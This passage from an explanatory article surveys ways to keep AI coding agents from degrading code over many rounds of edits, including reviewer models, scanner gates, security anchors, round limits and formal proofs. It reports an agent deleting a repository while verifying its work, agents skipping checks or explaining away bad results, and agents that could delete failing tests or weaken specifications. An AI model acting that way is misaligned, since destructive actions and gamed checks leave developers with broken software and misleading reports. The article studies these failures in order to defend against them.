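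Instructing the agent to verify its work raised the average success rate by at most 4 points. Review by a second model raised it by 3.9 to 9.5 points, depending on the task set and the type of review, and increased costs by no more than 25%. The reviewer started with a fresh context and could run its own checks, but it could not change the work. It reported problems to the first agent, which fixed them. Preventing the agent from finishing until it had checked its own work gave smaller gains on average than review did. The designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish also raised costs by about 50% to 75%.

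Checking can also do damage. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max was told to verify its work, and it deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that deployed the website. The model tried to rebuild what it had deleted but still failed the task, which it passed when it wasn't told to verify its work.

*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) also separated editing from checking. One agent planned the change, another made it, and a third ran the tests and returned a short diagnosis of any failure. Up to three repairs based on these diagnoses raised the success rate by 17.4 percentage points, to 68.6%. As in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the tests that guided the repairs also determined whether an edit counted as a success.

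Both studies measured success on single tasks, so they don't show how much damage a separate checker would prevent over many rounds. But they suggest that software should start the check, because an agent left to decide usually skips it. Agents may also explain away bad results, as they often did in Wang and colleagues' experiment with features built in stages.

### Asking for cleaner code

*SlopCodeBench* tested whether better instructions keep code well organised. An "anti-slop" prompt listed wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid, and a "plan-first" prompt required the agent to write a plan before any code. The table compares the anti-slop prompt with the benchmark's ordinary prompt, which contains only an instruction to solve the problem. Erosion and verbosity are averaged over whole runs.

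| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% → 42% | 46% → 31% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% → 28% | 33% → 24% | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% → 21% | 32% → 21% | 14.8% → 9.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, explicit guidance reduces initial erosion and verbosity by up to a third. That is about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion, judging by the main text, which gives reductions of up to 62.3% for initial erosion and 34.8% for initial verbosity. Over whole runs, the anti-slop prompt reduced erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%.

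The prompts improved the initial code but generally didn't slow its decline, which averaged 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. At that rate, a program that starts 20 points cleaner than another takes about 15 checkpoints to become as messy as the other was at the start. That is a useful delay, and no program in the benchmark has that many checkpoints. The one exception to the decline was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code got cleaner from start to finish.

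The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and the agents passed fewer checkpoints. GPT-5.5 passed 11 fewer of the 196 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt. The true drop may be smaller, because the scores for the ordinary prompt come from each model's best run.

Repeated measurement seems to work better than a standing instruction. Chapados and colleagues almost eliminated erosion by giving agents complexity reports as they worked, although much of the improvement came from moving code into helper functions. The result for standing instructions came from different models, so the two aren't directly comparable.

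### Scanning for vulnerabilities between rounds

A security scanner can identify problems for the model to repair, as in the cloud configurations that Agyekum and Santos studied, where the share of security checks passed rose by about 10 percentage points over three repairs. It can also be used to reject any edit that adds a warning.

Chen and colleagues tested scanner gates in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, using GPT-5-Nano and ten rounds of revision. The table's second column gives the share of chains that ended with more serious warnings from the scanner Semgrep than they started with. The third gives the share in which the AI reviewer found more hidden weaknesses.

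| Protection | More scanner warnings | More hidden weaknesses | Lines added and deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scanner gate | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test and scanner gates | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The zeros follow from the design, because a gate that rejects every new warning can't let the number of warnings rise. But hidden weaknesses became more common with the scanner gate than with no protection. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model responds to a clean scan as if it proved the code safe, then attempts larger reorganisations that cause damage the scanner can't detect.

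The evidence for this explanation is weak. With the scanner gate, the model changed almost exactly as many lines as it did without protection. The two percentages correspond to 20 and 12 of 96 chains, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both also depend on another model's judgement. A false sense of safety also wouldn't easily explain why hidden weaknesses fell back to 12.5% when the model faced both gates. The safer conclusion is that a scanner gate doesn't prevent hidden losses, though it's uncertain whether it causes more of them.

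The full system did much better because it also checks for protections that should be present. Before each edit, it searches the code for *anchors*, the pieces of code that security depends on. These include functions with names such as `validate_user_input`, any check between user input and a dangerous operation, and patterns such as parameterised queries. An edit has to pass the tests, add no scanner warnings, stay within a limit on changed lines and keep the essential anchors. If an edit fails, the model gets a report and tries again. If the model runs out of retries, the system keeps the old version.

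In the upload example, success would depend on which code the system had chosen as an anchor. The edit in round 3 removed the step that resolves the path but kept the comparison with the folder's name. An anchor on the comparison alone would have let the edit through, while a rule that the program must resolve every path before using it would have caught it.

This protection also blocks some useful work. The full system completed 77% of the requested revisions, but only 66% without the part that learns from rejected edits. Some of its safety may come from making fewer changes, although it changed only about a fifth fewer lines than a system with no protection. Finding all the important checks would be harder in a large project than in these small modules.

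### Limiting the number of rounds

Shukla and colleagues advise developers to allow at most three consecutive rounds of AI editing before a person reviews the code. After the review, the count starts again. They also recommend running a scanner between rounds and watching for sharp rises in complexity.

Their experiment gives little support for a limit of three rounds. They never tested a limit or included human review between rounds, so they couldn't compare a limit of three with one of two or five. They base the advice on the higher number of vulnerabilities in later rounds, but they report averages for rounds 3 to 7 together, which can't show that anything changes after the third. Vulnerabilities also appeared in the first two rounds, too early for a limit of three to prevent them.

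Tarshish and colleagues also stop after three repairs, but they chose that limit to balance accuracy against the amount of computation. Gains from repair loops often level off after two or three attempts. This plateau is a good reason to stop sending the same error back to the model, but a team can't infer from it how many different features an agent can safely add between reviews.

More frequent review should help if reviewers find the damage. Suppose each round damages 2% of the artifacts that are still sound, and each review finds and repairs half of all the damage present. After 30 rounds, the results would be:

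| Review | Number of reviews | Artifacts still sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55% |
| Every 10 rounds | 3 | 86% |
| Every 5 rounds | 6 | 91% |
| Every 3 rounds | 10 | 94% |

Each extra review helps a little less than the one before, with no threshold at three. The results depend much more on the assumption that reviewers find half the damage. If they find none, all four rows end at 55%. Human reviewers are also relatively poor at spotting problems with input validation and authentication, according to the study of Chromium OS reviews, so restarting the count after a review can give false reassurance.

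### Proving that the property still holds

A test checks some inputs. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, and a computer can check the proof. For the upload function, the process would be:

1. Someone writes a precise statement, called a *specification*: for every possible file name, the function either rejects the upload or writes the file inside `/srv/uploads`.
2. The agent writes a proof that the current code satisfies the specification.
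3. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof.
4. After each edit, the checker runs again on the new code. If the old proof no longer works, the agent has to find a new proof of the same statement, or the software rejects the edit.

The edit in round 3 could not pass this process, because the name `../app/settings.py` is a counterexample and no valid proof exists, however many tests the code passes. But the agent could still make the function faster safely, for example by rejecting every name that contains a slash or starts with a dot. The specification protects the result but lets the agent change the code that produces it, whereas an anchor may block a harmless rewrite.

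Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the agent has to try again. The checker is small and has been verified, so an agent is very unlikely to get a false proof past it.

Until recently, such proofs took experts years of work, which ruled them out for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these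 tests into specifications, and the proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common in ordinary computers than x86. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete x86 program on Linux. Leip's employer, Zellic, sells security services.

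A more important limit is that the 239 proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a program can give wrong answers without any of these. The unsafe upload function, for example, writes the file to the wrong place without crashing. Most of the regressions in Ma and colleagues' experiment, such as rejecting an empty basket or dropping repeated items, could also occur in a program proven never to crash. OpenNET does report one proof of correctness, in which Claude showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib follows the published standard.

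Keeping a proof valid through many edits may also take a lot of work. These proofs are about compiled machine code, and OpenNET gives their length as around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. A small edit to the source can change many of those instructions, and the agent has to repair the proof to match. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that maintains such proofs over a long series of AI edits.

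### Proofs of the wrong thing

Proofs also fail to protect a property when the specification is missing or too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for one set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so the verifier had checked little more than that the program would finish and not break the language's rules. Opus was following its instructions, because the example in the prompt did not state the expected result either.

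Requiring a specification reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Vempaty and colleagues' system accepts a program only if its proof refers to a separately written specification, but 11% to 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification says only that the result must be at least zero, a function that always returns zero satisfies it, and the proof is valid.

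A proof can also describe something other than the current code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a developer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 describe an existing program in a mathematical language, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They work for a company that sells verification, and they accept that this is an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. If an agent later edits the program but not the model, the old proof will still pass. A proof protects the property through later edits only if a tool derives the model from the latest code each time.

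### Keeping the agent away from the checks

All these measures protect only what somebody has written down as a test, scanner rule, anchor or specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which break a program's unwritten rules. The simplest methods worked best. Models may therefore help people discover unwritten rules, but someone still has to turn each rule into a check before the next edit.

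The agent also must not be able to weaken the check. An agent that can edit the tests can get past a failing test by deleting it or changing the expected answer. An agent that can edit the specification can replace it with a statement that is always true.

Even Chen and colleagues' system relaxes some of its anchors. If edits repeatedly violate an anchor and the system eventually accepts one of them, it may reduce the anchor to a warning. It also drops a medium-priority anchor once the protected code has been missing for ten rounds. This stops outdated anchors from blocking useful work, but repeated violations can also weaken or remove an anchor.

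Some checks have to change. If the owner of the upload function decides to store PDFs in a second folder, the old specification becomes wrong. The editing agent can propose a new specification, but a person or a separate reviewer should approve it before the agent changes the code. Otherwise the agent could change the specification to fit a faulty edit.

For the upload function, one extra test that tried to save a file as `../app/settings.py` would have been enough. It would have failed in round 3, provided the agent couldn't remove it.
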